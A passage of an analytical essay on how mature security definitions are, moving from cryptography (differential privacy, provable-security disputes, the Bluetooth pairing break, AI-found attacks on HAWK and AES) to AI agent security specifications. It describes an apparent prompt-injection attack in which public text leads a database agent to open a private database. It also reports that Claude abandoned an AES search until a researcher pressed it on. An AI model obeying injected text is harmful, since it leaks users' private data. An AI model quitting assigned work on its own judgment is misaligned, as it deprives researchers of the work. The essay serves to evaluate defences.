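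Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim found a broader problem in 2003. Accurate answers to enough statistical questions let an attacker reconstruct most of a database. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, which applies to the process that produces the output. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A process M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

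Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

For example, a survey could ask people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Otherwise the person flips again, answering "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Users say "yes" with probability ¾ and non-users with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the survey asks again and everyone flips new coins, the probabilities of two yeses are 9/16 and 1/16. The ratio becomes 9 and ε doubles to about 2.2. The ε values of separate releases add up, so privacy declines at a known rate as an organisation publishes more.

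The bound also holds whatever else the attacker knows, including the voter list. Other researchers have built a large theory on the definition, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Many organisations still use k-anonymity, which is easier to explain.

People still dispute how to choose ε. The Census Bureau set a total of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the worst-case guarantee is very weak. Supporters reply that the worst case greatly overstates what a realistic attacker could learn. Steven Ruggles and other demographers raised the opposite objection, that the method protects data far more than the law requires and makes the data less useful. Users must also decide whether the guarantee covers a person, a household or a single message. The definition also allows harm from general findings. If a study links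 smoking to cancer, an insurer may charge a known smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part.

### What a security proof is worth

Koblitz and Menezes have criticised "provable security" since 2004. They accept that proofs make authors more precise and rule out some attacks, which lets testers concentrate on the others. But they think the word "proof" suggests certainty and discourages people from looking further. They prefer the word "argument", because any well-educated person may question an argument.

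One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices send each other the x and y coordinates of a point on an elliptic curve. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and their owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure in 2009. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the procedure by changing the y coordinates to zero in transit. The displayed numbers still matched, because the devices computed them from the x coordinates alone. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker also knew. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the displayed number depended on all of it.

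A correct proof about the right protocol may also guarantee very little. Suppose a reduction turns an attacker who succeeds with probability p into a program that solves a hard problem with probability p/2^40. If nobody can solve the problem with probability above 2^−60, the theorem only limits p to 2^−20, or about one in a million. Koblitz and Menezes call the factor of 2^40 a tightness gap.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called Koblitz and Menezes's earlier claims "utterly wrong". His main argument is that adversaries act after the designer has finished and push the system into unusual states, where the designer's intuition about normal conditions is a poor guide. The only assumptions he considers justified are about the adversary's computing ability. He also answers the objection that a proof merely swaps one assumption for another, arguing that simple assumptions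 are easier to judge. For instance, intuition suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could not exist for hard problems, but they do exist if one-way functions exist, which is much easier to believe.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich also dislikes the term "provable security", and he says that applying theory in practice takes judgement. They differ over what to trust when analysis and experience conflict. Koblitz and Menezes give a good example, Hugo Krawczyk's redesign of the key agreement protocol MQV. He left out a check on public keys because his proof did not seem to need it. The check was there to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it.

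Goldreich's defenders could fairly reply that Krawczyk's proof had flaws and that Lindell's described a different protocol, so both cases call for more rigour. But a user who is told only that a proof exists can't tell whether it has either problem. A proof that outsiders can recheck against the system in use is a much better sign of maturity.

Software can do part of the work of checking that a security proof applies to the product. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) uses the proof assistant Rocq to show that compiling code written in Jasmin, a language for cryptographic software, preserves security properties stated as games. This removes one possible difference between the analysed program and the running one. People still have to compare the theorem with the product, as Lindell's simplified version of Bluetooth shows.

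### Quiet years and perfect scores

Koblitz and Menezes describe the Bluetooth attack as simple and straightforward, yet nobody published it for nine years. A long period without attacks may only mean that few people looked, and Goldwasser warns against basing confidence on it. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography "have always existed".

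A success rate of zero on a fixed benchmark has the same defect. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents protected by CaMeL against OMNI-Leak, a known attack that uses public text to make a database agent open a private database. The attack failed in all five attempts. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, since an attack that works 45% of the time fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. CaMeL doesn't let the public text add a database call to the plan, which is a better reason to trust the result. Fixed attacks also rarely succeed against teams of CaMeL agents, even though these teams can lack that protection.

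*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) offers a more informative test. An AI model receives a cipher and chooses a security game that it thinks it can win, such as recovering the key using encryption and decryption requests. It then writes an attack program, which the evaluators run automatically. A score of zero means that the model looked for a new attack and didn't find one within its budget, but a different searcher or a larger budget might.

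### What AI found in two ciphers

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported new attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers included Leiden University researcher Léo Ducas, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition.

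HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack. Mythos found a useful one in about 60 hours. The expected number of operations needed to recover a key in the small version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling the key size, but that would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), Matthew Green judges that HAWK will very likely not become a standard. He found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

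The other target was AES, which encrypts a block by repeating the same scrambling step for 10 or more rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can carry it out. Green considers the result a modest advance on work from 2013 and isn't sure the whole speed-up is real, because an attack that nobody can run is hard to check. Mythos found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

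Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges. Both changed estimates of the effort an attack requires but left the security definitions alone. Zhang (2026) argues in *What AI Cannot Solve* that this is the general pattern, because the definitions already cover every efficient adversary, including an AI, and only the hardness assumptions are in doubt. This works in cryptography because the security games limit the adversary's computation but not its ingenuity. An AI specification that assumes attackers are few, or that they need months of skilled work, would have to change its threat model.

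### How much a failed search proves

A quiet period is more reassuring when someone would probably have found a flaw during it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw. If a year of casual attention would expose such a flaw 10% of the time, a quiet year only lowers that chance to about 18%. If a determined search that would expose it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%.

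In most past periods without new attacks, only a few experts were looking. A search can now cost $100,000, so far more people can afford one, including for schemes that experts never had time to examine. The lack of past attacks is therefore weak evidence that none will be found in the next year, as HAWK's designers discovered. But a failed search by a strong AI system can be more reassuring than decades in which few people looked.

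Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 include an informative failure and a quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind the ML-KEM standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack's advantage appears only when a size parameter called the degree is extremely large, whereas the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM this way. The attack greatly changes the asymptotic picture but does not reduce the computation needed to break any standard, though CIRG expects improvements soon.

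Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These details matter because a search can fail for lack of effort. In the first AES runs, Claude stopped after concluding that the cipher was too well studied for it to find anything, and a researcher had to keep urging it to continue.

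### Making attacks too expensive

NIST quotes Vassilev as aiming for "a state where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", rather than for AI systems that block every attack. He compares this with ordinary software, where finding and using an unknown flaw has often taken a national government's resources. A company can pursue this goal without a hard mathematical problem to rely on, and it can pay testers to estimate the cost.

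Such an estimate is only an upper limit, and it goes out of date as models improve. Attackers can also reuse what they find. Vassilev himself notes that a flaw in one company's system soon leads to attacks on other systems that share it. If a search costs $100,000 and the result works on 10,000 mailboxes, the attacker has paid $10 per mailbox. The email company should therefore compare the cost of a search with the value of everything the attack would open, not just one user's data.

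In encryption, a slightly longer key adds little computation for the user and can multiply the attacker's work enormously. A company that spends twice as much on red-teaming a language model has no comparable assurance. Its attackers may have to work twice as hard, or they may find a kind of prompt that the red team never considered.

### Three AI specifications

The table applies the signs to three specifications as they stood in late 2026.

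| Sign | Agent control-flow integrity | AIOracle game | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent definitions agree | Partly: similar wording, no proof of equivalence | No rival definition to compare | No: successive versions make different demands |
| New attacks leave the definition alone | Partly: branch steering led to a second property | Not yet tested | No: obfuscated arguments forced a revision |
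| Others build on it | Yes | Too early to judge | Yes |
| Guarantees survive composition | Not when agents delegate, unless the interface changes | Only if an empty answer counts as success | Not established |
| Proofs can be rechecked | Partly: Lean has checked a proof for a related language | Only by hand, and one proof sketch has a gap | Partly: one result is in Lean, and a later theorem needed correcting |
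| Attack costs are measured and stable | No: researchers report success rates, mostly for fixed attacks | No: a measure exists, but no stable results | No |

Control-flow integrity comes closest to maturity, though its definitions don't match exactly. Zingrillo and colleagues derive the agent's plan from the user's request, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues also let tool descriptions shape it. The difference could matter if someone tampered with a tool description. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and the paper by Peters-Gill and colleagues, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

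It is debatable whether branch steering counts against the definition. Foerster and colleagues treat it as a threat to data flow, which control-flow integrity was never meant to prevent. On that view, the definition is sound but narrow, as chosen-ciphertext security was when timing attacks appeared. CaMeL's wide use is a good sign for the definition but not for the original software, which Nikolaou and colleagues note had not been formally verified.

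Debate has changed the most, but researchers found its main faults through theory and small experiments, before anyone depended on it to supervise a powerful model. The AIOracle game is the youngest of the three. Villa and colleagues say it explains some of the design choices in Progent and Conseca, two systems that restrict what agents may do. A harder test would be for an outsider to use the game to find an unknown flaw in such a system, as Rogaway did with dual counter mode.
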